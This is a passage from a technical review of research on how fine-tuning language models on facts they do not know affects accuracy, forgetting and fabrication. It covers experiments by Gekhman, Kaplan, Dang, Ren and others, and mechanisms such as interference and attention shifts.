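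Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose compared with no reasoning, from 21% to 26% on one set of questions and from 46% to 55% on the other. The content of the reasoning matters too. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning and the right one after listing the kings in order. The researchers also extracted the related facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This helped more than filler of similar length.

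The model can also invent the related facts. On the harder set of questions, 41% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26% when at least one was false. This is partly because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

The result of a knowledge test depends on whether the model is allowed to reason before answering, and on how the prompt asks it to reason. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that reasoning models recall facts better when the prompt explicitly tells them to think step by step. If the training answer states a fact straight away, a test without reasoning matches the training more closely.

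It isn't clear whether the argument about training depends on what a model has stored or on what it can retrieve. If a fact is stored but hard to retrieve, training on it might teach the model to retrieve facts rather than guess. None of these studies trained models separately on facts that were missing and facts that were stored but hard to retrieve.

### What a wrong test does to the training data

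A test that is too lenient counts some unknown facts as known. In the birthplace example, SliCK would count the birthplaces of the 200 strangers from the four big cities as known. If a developer then labels only the other 200 strangers "I don't know", the model is trained to decline for one group and name a city for the other, even though it can't tell the groups apart. By the blind-guess formula, if asked about 400 new strangers, it would decline for 200 and name one of the four cities for the rest, getting 30 right and 170 wrong. With a perfect test, it would have declined for all 400.

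If the developer instead removes the answers that the test marks as unknown, the same 200 lucky guesses stay in the data. The only unfamiliar people left are from big cities, so the model learns to name a big city for anyone unfamiliar.

A test that is too strict rejects facts that the model knows. If the developer deletes those facts from the training answers, the answers lose correct details, such as the year in the Warsaw answer, and the model may learn to say less than it could. If the developer uses "I don't know" labels instead, the model learns to decline questions that it can answer. Suppose the test wrongly rejects 60 of the 600 people the model knows, and those 60 don't differ systematically from the other 540. The model will then decline to answer questions about roughly 60 of the next 600 people it knows.

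With looser cutoffs, Becker and colleagues generally got models that made more supported claims, but a larger share of the models' claims were false. Researchers who only want to compare known and unknown facts can avoid most borderline cases by keeping only the extremes, as Kaplan and colleagues did. A developer preparing real training answers also has to decide what to do with the borderline claims.

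## Does training on unknown facts make a model less accurate?

Training on unknown facts makes a model less accurate in most controlled experiments, but the size of the harm depends on how long training lasts and what the researchers measure. Kang and colleagues could not measure the harm because they had no model trained only on familiar questions for comparison. Gekhman and colleagues included that comparison in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, the study that introduced SliCK. They trained one base model, PaLM 2-S, on many datasets that differed only in how many facts the model didn't know.

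### The same dataset with more and more unknown facts

Every dataset had 6,142 questions with correct answers, spread over 12 types such as "Where was X born?" and "Who is X married to?" The researchers varied the share of Unknown facts from 0 to 100%, filled the rest with known facts, and kept the mix of question types the same. They updated all of the model's weights for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which point the model answered every training question correctly. After each epoch, they also tested the model on a separate set of questions to find when accuracy peaked. The peak usually came between the fifth and tenth epochs, and stopping training at the peak is called early stopping.

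The final test had about 10,500 new questions of the same 12 types. None of the people, places or answers in it appeared in the training data, so the model could not have learned the answers during fine-tuning. About a third of the questions were Unknown, and the model got nearly all of those wrong whatever its training. So when one fine-tuned model scored lower than another, the main reason was that it had forgotten more of the facts the base model knew. The experiment therefore measures forgetting and can't detect an increase in fabrication.

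Models were less accurate when their training data contained more unknown facts, by up to 14 percentage points. But because the dataset size was fixed, more unknown facts also meant fewer known ones, which might have caused the drop. To check, the researchers removed the unknown examples from each dataset and trained on the rest. With early stopping, this made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, the models trained without unknown examples were clearly more accurate, and the gap grew in proportion to the share of unknown examples in the original dataset. These models were almost as accurate after 50 epochs as at their peak, so long training alone did little damage.

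The timing fits how quickly the model learned each kind of fact. When accuracy peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. As it went on to learn the rest, it got worse at the test. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the results from all datasets and epochs:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

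For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 − 8.3 × 0.5 = 36.4% after 50 epochs, when the model has learned every example. If we assume that at early stopping it had learned 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones, the formula predicts 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.45 − 8.3 × 0.05 = 39.8%. Accuracy should therefore fall by 3.4 points between early stopping and epoch 50. The real model's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. Both predictions are two to three points too low, but the predicted fall is roughly the right size.

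The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but that figure is less impressive than it looks because successive epochs of the same training run count as separate measurements, even though they are closely related. The comparison with training runs that left out the unknown examples is better evidence that those examples caused the decline.

Training on unknown facts also made the model less accurate on other subjects. Learning where obscure places are, for example, made it somewhat worse at recalling who founded a company. The researchers tested this with seven types of question that never appeared in training, such as "Who founded X?" and "Who performed X?". They had dropped five others that were too close to the training types. (Knowing where someone died, for instance, may depend on knowing where they were born.) Accuracy on the seven types fell by up to 6 points, compared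 with 14 on the training types. The formula for them also has smaller coefficients, +3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones.

### The best facts to train on

Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on each SliCK category separately, and on a mix of all four in their natural proportions. The table shows accuracy on all test questions and on the HighlyKnown ones.

| Facts in the training data | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
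|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

The accuracy of the model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. By the end of training, it gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions that the base model had reliably answered. Lower accuracy on HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions reduced the overall score by 13.6 points, while small gains on the other questions raised it by 1.9.

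MaybeKnown facts, which the model recalls less reliably, made better training data than HighlyKnown facts, which it recalls most reliably. Models trained on either category answered nearly all HighlyKnown questions correctly, but on MaybeKnown questions, the model trained on MaybeKnown facts scored 70% and the one trained on HighlyKnown facts scored 60%. With early stopping, the natural mix did just as well as MaybeKnown facts alone, even though about a third of the mix was unknown to the model. A developer who keeps only the facts a model recalls most reliably may therefore lose some accuracy.

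Kaplan and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model. Before fine-tuning, it answered about 15–17% of WeaklyKnown questions correctly. Training on HighlyKnown facts alone reduced this to 4–5%, but training on an equal mix of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts left it at about 14%.

In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained two other models on MaybeKnown facts only. Accuracy on new questions rose from 29.9% to 33.0% for Qwen2 7B and from 31.6% to 39.2% for Llama 3 8B. These gains confirm that MaybeKnown facts are useful. The researchers didn't train on the other categories alone, so the results don't show whether MaybeKnown facts are the best choice.

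Their results also show that a model can forget facts without training on any unknown ones. After fine-tuning, about 21% of the facts that had been HighlyKnown to Qwen2 no longer were. Some of that is noise, because about 9% of these facts changed category when the researchers tested the original model twice. But those facts all moved down just one category, to MaybeKnown, while 3,192 of the 34,426 facts fell further after fine-tuning.

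### Other models

Gekhman and colleagues acknowledged that one model was not enough to draw general conclusions. They used only one because sorting the questions into categories required generating more than 15 million answers, before any training. Two years later, Kaplan and colleagues, who include Gekhman, repeated the experiment on the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts.

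The smallest model peaked at 93% on the test facts in the first one or two epochs. As it learned the unknown facts, its accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of training, it ended at 96%. The two larger models ended at 85–86% with unknown facts and 95–97% without them. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell more, by 18 to 21 points across the three models, probably because the models were already less reliable at recalling them.

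These falls are much larger than the 4.2-point fall for PaLM 2-S with the same half-and-half mix, but the tests differ. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the base model reliably knew. Over half of Gekhman and colleagues' test questions were WeaklyKnown or Unknown, so PaLM 2-S had fewer correct answers to lose.

Two other groups ran similar experiments with invented people so that they could control exactly what a model knew. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial biographies. When they fine-tuned the models on new people, the models quickly lost facts about the earlier ones.

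Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, worked mainly with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major, and taught the model about some of them, the "known" people, through further pretraining. They used some of the known people for fine-tuning and kept others for the test. They then replaced all the known people in one type of fine-tuning question, such as questions about majors, with people the model had never seen. Accuracy on that type of question fell by more than half. It also fell, but by less, on the other three types and on real questions from EntityQuestions, the dataset Gekhman and colleagues used.

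Dang and colleagues found the same with questions that need a few steps of reasoning. In one example, the model had to state a person's major and then say which field it belongs to. When the people in one such task were unknown to the model, training on it made the model worse at that task, at other reasoning tasks and at plain factual questions. Accuracy fell more on the plain questions than on the other reasoning tasks.

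Training on unknown facts doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. Kaplan and colleagues also taught Qwen a million facts about places named with random codes, and its accuracy on real places fell by at most 4 points.

### The length of training

Few developers fine-tune for 50 epochs. Dang and colleagues describe one, three and five epochs as typical. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown examples did little harm at five to ten epochs, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning would be safe.

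But the number of epochs is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Gekhman and colleagues updated the weights after every 128 examples, or 48 times per epoch. Early stopping came after roughly 240 to 480 updates, and the full run had 2,400. Kaplan and colleagues updated the weights after every 16 examples, or 1,000 times per epoch, and their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was five times as high. In their experiment, accuracy began to fall after the first one or two epochs. A developer using similar settings could make a model less accurate within a normal three-epoch run.

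Dang and colleagues also trained for three epochs. They used 20 epochs when they wanted the model to learn most of the unknown facts, so the large losses in accuracy after three epochs probably came before it had learned many of them. In PaLM 2-S, by contrast, unknown examples did little harm until the model learned them.

Early stopping is a partial solution. It works well when all the training data is for one task and a developer can test the model on that task after every epoch. Ordinary assistant training covers many tasks, and Gekhman and colleagues point out that the best stopping point may differ from task to task.

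### Correct answers and the model's own mistakes

Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, also found harm after three epochs, this time with multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering and law. They tested four base models, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, and made three training sets of equal size for each:

- Questions the base model got right, with the correct answers.
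- Questions it got wrong, with the correct answers.
- The same questions it got wrong, with the model's own wrong answers.

Each training set also included the same amount of general instruction data. In all 48 comparisons, the models trained on questions they already got right did better than the models trained on correct answers they didn't know. The gap averaged 11 points on new questions from the same datasets and about 15 points on the MMLU exam. It was equally large in MMLU subjects unrelated to the training questions.

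More surprisingly, the model's own wrong answers usually made better training data than the correct ones. They led to higher accuracy in 45 of the 48 comparisons, by 5 to 10 points on average. After training on history questions, for example, Mistral 7B scored as follows on the history questions in MMLU:

| Training answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct and known | 67.7% |
| Wrong, but the model's own | 50.1% |
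| Correct and unknown | 29.4% |

The last score is barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model may have scored this low partly because it learned to avoid its first choice, and not only because it lacked knowledge. In the training set with correct but unknown answers, the right option was never the one the base model favored, so a model could do well by avoiding that option. Doing the same on an exam where its first choice is often right would sharply lower its score. This shortcut isn't available on questions without options, so the effect may differ in size for ordinary answers.

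In another experiment, Ren and colleagues kept the correct but unknown answers and added to each prompt the facts needed to answer the question. Average accuracy across three models rose from 35.6% to 42.8%. This fits the argument that the harm comes from asking a model to supply facts it doesn't have.

In one experiment, they mixed correct but unknown answers with the model's own wrong answers in various proportions. Accuracy was usually highest after training on a mixture, not on the model's own answers alone. This seems to count against matching training data to a model's knowledge, but it doesn't imply that adding unknown facts to a dataset of known ones would help, because neither kind of answer was both true and known.

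Ren and colleagues also compared how each of 96 fine-tuned models ranked the answer options before and after training. The models whose rankings changed least tended to be the most accurate, even on questions from the field they had trained on. The correlation was strong for Mistral 7B and weak for Llama 2 7B.

### From short questions to full answers

Real assistant data consist mostly of longer answers that mix known and unknown claims. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers, and tested it on facts it knew before fine-tuning. Its accuracy ended at 79.5%, which was 7.4 points below the highest level in any of their runs but only about 2.5 points below the base model. They didn't train on a version of Alpaca without the unknown facts, so some of the loss may have other causes.

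Becker and colleagues varied the share of unknown claims directly. They started from the crowd-written answers described earlier and used their recall test to sort the factual claims into known and unknown for Qwen3-4B-Base. They made three versions of the training set, in which 100%, 50% or none of the factual claims in each answer were known. Claims that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions, stayed in all three. Each version had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The researchers trained a model on each version for five epochs, then asked the resulting models for 500 biographies.

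| Known share of factual claims in training | Requests declined | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore (refusals count as 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4% |

Almost all of the improvement came between 50% and 100%, and the share of supported claims barely differed between training on half known claims and training on none. If the linear pattern from PaLM 2-S applied here, the 50% model would have scored about halfway between the other two. The same jump appeared on WildHalu, a set of 500 people, places and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The shares of supported claims there were 84.7% for the 100% model, 78.7% for the 50% model and 79.0% for the 0% model.

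Much of the gain in FActScore comes from refusals. When refusals are excluded, the average for biographies is about 47% for the model trained only on known claims and 37% for the 50% model. This reduces the gain from 31 points to about 10, and some of those 10 points probably come from declining requests about obscure people. The model trained only on known claims made about 2,500 unsupported claims, compared with about 6,500 for the 50% model, but it also made 1,589 fewer supported claims.

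All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, so the number alone can't explain why one of them declined so much more often. A likelier reason is the content of the answers they saw alongside the refusals. A refusal replaced an answer when the recall test had removed so much of it that what was left wasn't useful. When the remaining answers contained only known claims, the training examples showed the model answering when it knew the facts and declining when it didn't. When they contained many unknown claims, the model also saw examples of answering without knowing. Kang and colleagues' experiment with randomly placed "I don't know" labels also supports this explanation.

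Dang and colleagues found a different pattern when they replaced between 5% and 100% of the known people in one type of question with unknown ones. As long as some known people remained, accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply once most were unknown. When the researchers removed all the known people and added the same number of unknown ones, even a few unknown people made accuracy fall sharply. They concluded that a small set of facts can do a lot of harm if the model knows none of them. On this evidence, a developer can't judge a dataset by its overall share of unknown facts, because a 5% share could be fairly safe if scattered among known facts of the same type, but harmful if it makes up a whole type.

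The jump in Becker and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, came from removing the last unknown claims. The experiment used one base model and one dataset, and the training answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the fully known version and 12.6 in the fully unknown one. Dang and colleagues tested facts that the model had learned before fine-tuning, while many of Becker and colleagues' 500 biographies were about people a small model may know little about. Becker and colleagues also trained for only about 325 updates, at the same learning rate as Gekhman and colleagues. In PaLM 2-S, unknown examples had hardly affected stored facts by that point, so the difference between the biography models may have more to do with when they answer than with facts they have lost.

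## Is the cause a habit of guessing or damage to stored facts?

Training on unknown facts can make a model lose facts it knew and answer questions it should decline. These two effects may have different causes. Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the lost facts and worked out what each predicts.

One possible cause is the habit Schulman and Goldberg described of answering whether or not the model knows. If this habit causes the losses in accuracy, training on any kind of unknown fact should do similar harm, because it always rewards an answer the model had no basis for.

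Another explanation is limited storage. A model has a fixed number of weights, and once they are nearly full, new facts can only fit by displacing old ones. If this is the cause, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect stored facts of every kind.

The third is interference. A model stores facts about similar things in overlapping ways, so training it on one town's location can change its answers about other towns. If this is the cause, training on new facts should damage similar stored facts the most and other facts very little.

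### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

To separate these predictions, Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B made-up answers to questions of the form "Which country is X located in?" Each answer was a real country picked at random. The training data came in two versions that differed only in the place names. For one version, the researchers cut real place names into tokens and recombined the pieces, so that Bergamo and Pasadena gave "Bergadena", and discarded any result that was a real place. For the other, they used random codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Each model learned between a thousand and a million of these facts. The researchers then tested the models on real places whose countries the base model reliably knew.

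All the models learned their new facts completely and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly. On the test, however, a million name-like places lowered accuracy by 39 points from its peak, while a million codes lowered it by at most 4. Even small sets of name-like places lowered it by several points. The type of answer made little difference, since a million name-like places still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points when the researchers replaced the real countries with made-up country names or codes.

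These results are evidence against limited storage as the cause. A million eight-character codes, each paired with one of about 200 countries, take roughly 40 million bits to store, a small amount for a model with 1.5 billion weights. The experiment doesn't test a model close to its storage limit.

Kaplan and colleagues also made names that were partly code by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Before any training, they used cosine similarity to measure how closely the base model's vectors for each kind of name resembled those for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They then taught the model 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

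| Place names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Recombined names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Recombined names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The model's internal representations of the real places changed too. The researchers measured this drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between a place's vector before and after training. It rose to about 5% in the first epoch with either kind of name, as the model learned the question format. It then stayed there for the model learning codes but climbed to about 11% for the one learning name-like places. The representations of the real places moved away from those of the invented ones and also changed position relative to one another.

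Kaplan and colleagues consider these results hard to reconcile with a habit of answering, since the training differed only in the names. That is right for a habit that affects all questions equally, but what a model learns from one question usually carries over more to similar questions. A habit learned on codes might apply only to things that look like codes, while one learned on the name Bergadena would extend to Bergamo. Such habits would produce much the same graded results. A better argument against the habit is that it doesn't explain why a model would get a known fact wrong, since a model that always answers can still give the right answer when it knows it.

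The name-like places are the more realistic case for developers. Typical training answers are about people and places with ordinary names, so the unknown facts in them resemble facts the model already has.

### How one fact disturbs another

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity with a simple model of memory. Each place x has a key kₓ, which is the model's vector for its name, and each country y has an output vector u_y. The memory is a table of weights W. To store the fact that Milan is in Italy, we add the product of Italy's output vector and Milan's key to W. To look up a place, we multiply W by its key and compare the result with each country's vector:

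score of country y for place x = u_y · (W kₓ)

The country with the highest score is the answer. All the facts share one table, so in every look-up each stored place adds to its own country's score, in proportion to how similar its key is to the one we are looking up.

Fine-tuning writes into the same table. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the scores for Milan by

change in score of y = η × [u_y · (u_Greece − ū)] × [k_Bergadena · k_Milan]

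Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the countries' vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them for Bergadena. The first bracket determines which countries gain or lose, and shrinks as the model learns the new fact. The second bracket is the similarity of the two keys, which determines how strongly the step affects Milan.

Suppose Italy leads Greece by 1 point when the model looks up Milan, and learning a new Greek place adds 1 point to Greece's score for that place. If Bergadena's key has a similarity of 0.6 to Milan's, learning it adds 0.6 points to Greece's score for Milan, cutting Italy's lead to 0.4. After one more Greek place with an equally similar name, Greece leads by 0.2 and the model puts Milan in Greece. Two codes with a similarity of 0.1 would have added only 0.2 points in total.

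When the new places are in many different countries, their effects partly cancel. The typical size of the combined disturbance then grows with the square root of the number of new facts, so a hundred times as many facts disturb an old one ten times as much. Kaplan and colleagues write the chance of losing an old fact as

P(forget) ≈ g( m ÷ (η √(S/d)) )

where g is a decreasing function, m is the right answer's lead over its closest competitor, d is the length of the vectors, and S is the number of new facts times their average squared similarity to the old one. The model easily loses facts with a small lead, which fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown facts.

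The formula ranks the four kinds of names correctly when the number of facts is the same, but it can rank them wrongly when that number changes too. For 10,000 name-like places, S is about 10,000 × 0.71², or 5,000. For a million codes, it is about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 200,000. The codes should therefore have done more harm, but they lowered accuracy by at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the places. This is probably because a language model's vectors are quite similar even for unrelated text, so a similarity of 0.45 overstates how much a code and a city overlap. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative. Its derivation also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, whereas the experiment reused the same countries.

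In a crowded memory, new facts can interfere with old ones even when the names aren't similar. Zucchet and colleagues built a small network that linked 8,192 random keys, each a list of 64 numbers, to 30 possible answers. When they trained it on new random pairs, it quickly lost old ones, much as their language models had done with biographies. At most 64 such keys can all be at right angles to one another, so thousands of them must overlap. Interference and limited storage therefore can't be clearly separated in this kind of memory.

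### Ignoring the name

A model can also get a question wrong while the fact is still in its weights. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) traced such errors to attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each earlier word contributes to the next prediction. When someone asks for a person's occupation, attention to the name helps the model recall the stored fact, while attention to the word "occupation" favors common jobs such as actor.

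Suppose a model has stored that a certain woman was a poet. Her name adds 3 points to "poet" and the word "occupation" adds 1 point to "actor", each multiplied by its share of the attention. With equal shares, "poet" wins by 1.5 to 0.5. If the name's share falls to 20%, "actor" wins by 0.8 to 0.6. A famous poet's name might add 8 points, and "poet" would then still win at a 20% share, by 1.6 to 0.8.

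Ghosal and colleagues proved that, in a one-layer model, training shifts attention toward whichever part of the question better predicts the training answer:

shift of attention toward the name ∝ relevance of the name − relevance of the question's wording

The name is more relevant and gains attention when the model has stored the fact well, but the wording gains attention instead when it has stored the fact poorly. Other questions of the same type share this wording, so the model then gives less attention to the names in those questions too.

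They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with questions about countries, sports and occupations. Every training answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor". They trained one model on questions about well-known subjects, such as Chrysler, and another on questions about obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. On new questions with other answers, the model trained on well-known subjects scored 44.5% and the other scored 37.4%. Both had seen the same mix of question types and answers, so different guessing habits can't explain the gap. The model trained on obscure subjects also gave less attention to the subjects' names. As in the example of the famous poet, the two models did about equally well on the fifth of test questions with the most popular subjects and differed on those with less popular ones.

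This can happen even when the model has some knowledge of the training facts. In a simulation, Ghosal and colleagues found the same gap even though the model had seen every fact in pretraining and could recall it in its original form. With real questions, however, training on a random half of the set worked almost as well as training on the most popular half, which suggests that some well-known facts can offset much of the harm from obscure ones.

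Dang and colleagues found a similar shift in their experiments with invented people. As the share of unknown people rose and accuracy fell, the model gave less attention to the person's name at the start of its answer. To test whether attention was the cause, they added a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers. Accuracy then fell much less, both on the type of question that had unknown people and on real questions from Wikidata. On the real questions, however, attention to names fell even further than without the penalty, so less attention to the name can't be the whole explanation.

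Another of their experiments suggests that many of the lost facts were still in the weights. They trained a model first on unknown people and then on known people, who made up 20% of the data. The model was almost as accurate as one trained entirely on known people when tested on a separate set of people it had learned about before fine-tuning. It was less accurate when trained on the same data in random order. If training on unknown people had erased the stored facts, a few questions about different people could hardly have restored them. But the model had probably not memorized most of the unknown people, and facts that a model loses while memorizing new ones may be harder to recover.

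Zucchet and colleagues' results suggest that changes in attention don't cause the loss. When they fine-tuned their language models on new people, accuracy on the earlier people collapsed within a few hundred updates, well before the models had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns barely changed. Their small network, which had no attention, also lost facts. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold many of a model's facts, accuracy on known facts fell to 78.2%, about the same as the 78.0% they got when they updated every layer.

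The format of the training data may explain part of the disagreement. Zucchet and colleagues used the same style of biography before and during fine-tuning, so their models had already learned where to find the name. Ghosal and colleagues started with base models that still had to learn a question-and-answer format, and the choice of training facts may matter more while a model is learning the format.

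### Harm to unrelated questions

Training PaLM 2-S on unknown facts about the locations of places made it worse at naming companies' founders. Gekhman and colleagues took this as further support for the idea that the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with invented places can't settle the matter, because all their questions asked for a country.

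Interference in the simple memory model doesn't easily explain this result. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece mainly raises the score of "Greece", which is unlikely to overtake a person's name as the answer to "Who founded X?". Learning this fact could still disturb answers about founders if the output vectors of countries and founders overlap, or if training changes the keys, which the memory model treats as fixed.

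Learning a new fact can change a model's answers about unrelated subjects. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a model that learned from a single text that vermilion is the color of joy. The model then gave vermilion as the color of human skin, polluted water and sand, replacing answers to which it had given high probability before. The best predictor of how far a word would spread was its probability before training. These questions all ask for a color, however, so the experiment doesn't explain harm to questions that need a different kind of answer.

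The wording of the questions may matter more than their subject. Dang and colleagues trained models on reasoning tasks about people the models didn't know, then tested them on rewritten versions of the same tasks about people they did know. The table shows how much less accurate these models were than models trained on known people.

| Version of the task in the test | Overlap in wording | Fall in accuracy |
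|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Accuracy fell most on tasks worded like the training questions, even when they required a different kind of answer. If training on unknown facts teaches a model to rely on the form of a question and neglect the name, it should do some harm to any short question about a named person or thing. In PaLM 2-S, learning unknown facts harmed unrelated types of question about a third as much as the types in the training data, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The wrong answers would be better evidence. When asked who founded something, a model that neglects the name should answer with common founders, while direct interference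 should produce places from the training data.

### People the model never knew

Kaplan and colleagues measured how much models forgot facts, so their result doesn't refute the idea that a habit of guessing causes fabrication. A model that had learned a million codes might have become much more likely to make up a country for a village it had no information about, and their test would not have detected the change.

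Kang and colleagues found that changing the answers to unfamiliar training questions changed what the model said about other unfamiliar subjects. This is still the most direct evidence on fabrication. Interference between stored facts does not obviously explain why a model would learn to say "I don't know" more often as questions become less familiar.

But a model can become overconfident about people it has not seen, even without fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues pretrained a model on biographies of 64,000 invented people and tested it on 16,000 others. Early in training, the model gave each university or birthplace a probability that matched its frequency in the population. Soon after it began to learn facts about individuals, its loss on the unseen people rose above the loss from guessing by those frequencies, because it put too much probability on particular wrong answers. It remained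 less confident about these people than about those it had seen.

This is compatible with the finding that base models are often well calibrated. Calibration is an average over questions like those in the training data, and every person in this test was new.

The memory model suggests why this might happen. A look-up produces scores for any key, including the key of a name the model has never seen, and the highest scores go to the answers of stored people with similar names. Similarity between names could therefore contribute to fabrication as well as forgetting. Zucchet and colleagues raise the related possibility that storing more people in the same number of neurons would push their keys closer together and make strangers harder to tell apart from known people, but they left this for future work.

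Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied how much ordinary training changes inside a model by comparing the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with versions that had gone through SFT alone or the full sequence of later training. To locate a fact, they gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one of the model's internal vectors with the matching vector from "The city of Paris is in France". If the model's answer moved from false toward true, the replaced vector carried relevant knowledge.

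For Llama, the maps were nearly identical before and after the later training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in the trained versions, but vectors from the trained versions often failed in the base model. The later training had apparently added new representations and left the old ones usable. The direction that separates true statements from false ones also stayed much the same, but the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed.

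Widespread damage to well-known facts therefore seems unlikely in these models. But the maps are averages over many simple statements, so they can't show whether a model has lost particular facts. They also provide little evidence about fabrication, because Du and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests, not refusals to answer questions the model doesn't know the answer to.

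## Is it better to train a model on its own answers?

One way to keep unknown facts out of the training data is to have the base model write the answers. These come from its own weights, so they should contain little that is new to it. Ren and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect this to work, since a model's own wrong choices on multiple-choice questions usually made better training data than correct answers it didn't know.

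To make a base model answer questions, developers put a few solved examples in the prompt and then sample an answer. Training on these samples teaches the model to answer the same way without the examples. Let P₀(y) be the probability of answer y when the model sees the examples, and P(y) its probability after training, when the model sees only the question. The average loss is

−Σ P₀(y) log P(y) = H(P₀) + KL(P₀ ‖ P)

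This is the blind-guess formula with the model's own answers in place of the demonstrator's. The loss is lowest when P equals P₀, so a perfectly trained model recalls facts and guesses exactly as the base model did with the examples. In theory, then, training a model on its own answers teaches it to guess neither more nor less.

Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which favors the most likely answers. Suppose the base model's guesses about strangers' birthplaces follow the distribution in the earlier example, with London at 20%. At a temperature of 0.7, it would answer "London" for about 39% of the strangers (if each town is a single token). The trained model would learn that higher rate, although only 20% of these people come from London.

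### Biographies written with and without Wikipedia

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first tested the idea on biographies, using the base model Llama 2 7B. They chose 500 people and had a larger model, Llama 2 70B Chat, write biographies of five of them to serve as examples. The base model then wrote ten biographies of each of the other 495 people. For comparison, it also wrote biographies when its prompt included ten Wikipedia passages about the person. They fine-tuned the base model separately on each set and asked the resulting models for biographies of 183 other people, without any passages.

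They also tried DPO with two kinds of preference pair. In one, both biographies were the model's own, and the preferred one had the higher FActScore. In the other, the preferred biography was written with Wikipedia and the rejected one was the model's own.

| Model | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with examples | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
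| Base model with examples and Wikipedia | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with Wikipedia | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies preferred | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with Wikipedia preferred | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The biographies written with Wikipedia were much more accurate than the model's own, yet training on them produced a less accurate model. With SFT, the difference was 2.2 points, or about two more false claims per biography. Lin and colleagues give no margin of error, and with 183 biographies a difference this small could be partly due to chance. The model trained on its own biographies scored about the same as the base model with examples, as the formula predicts.

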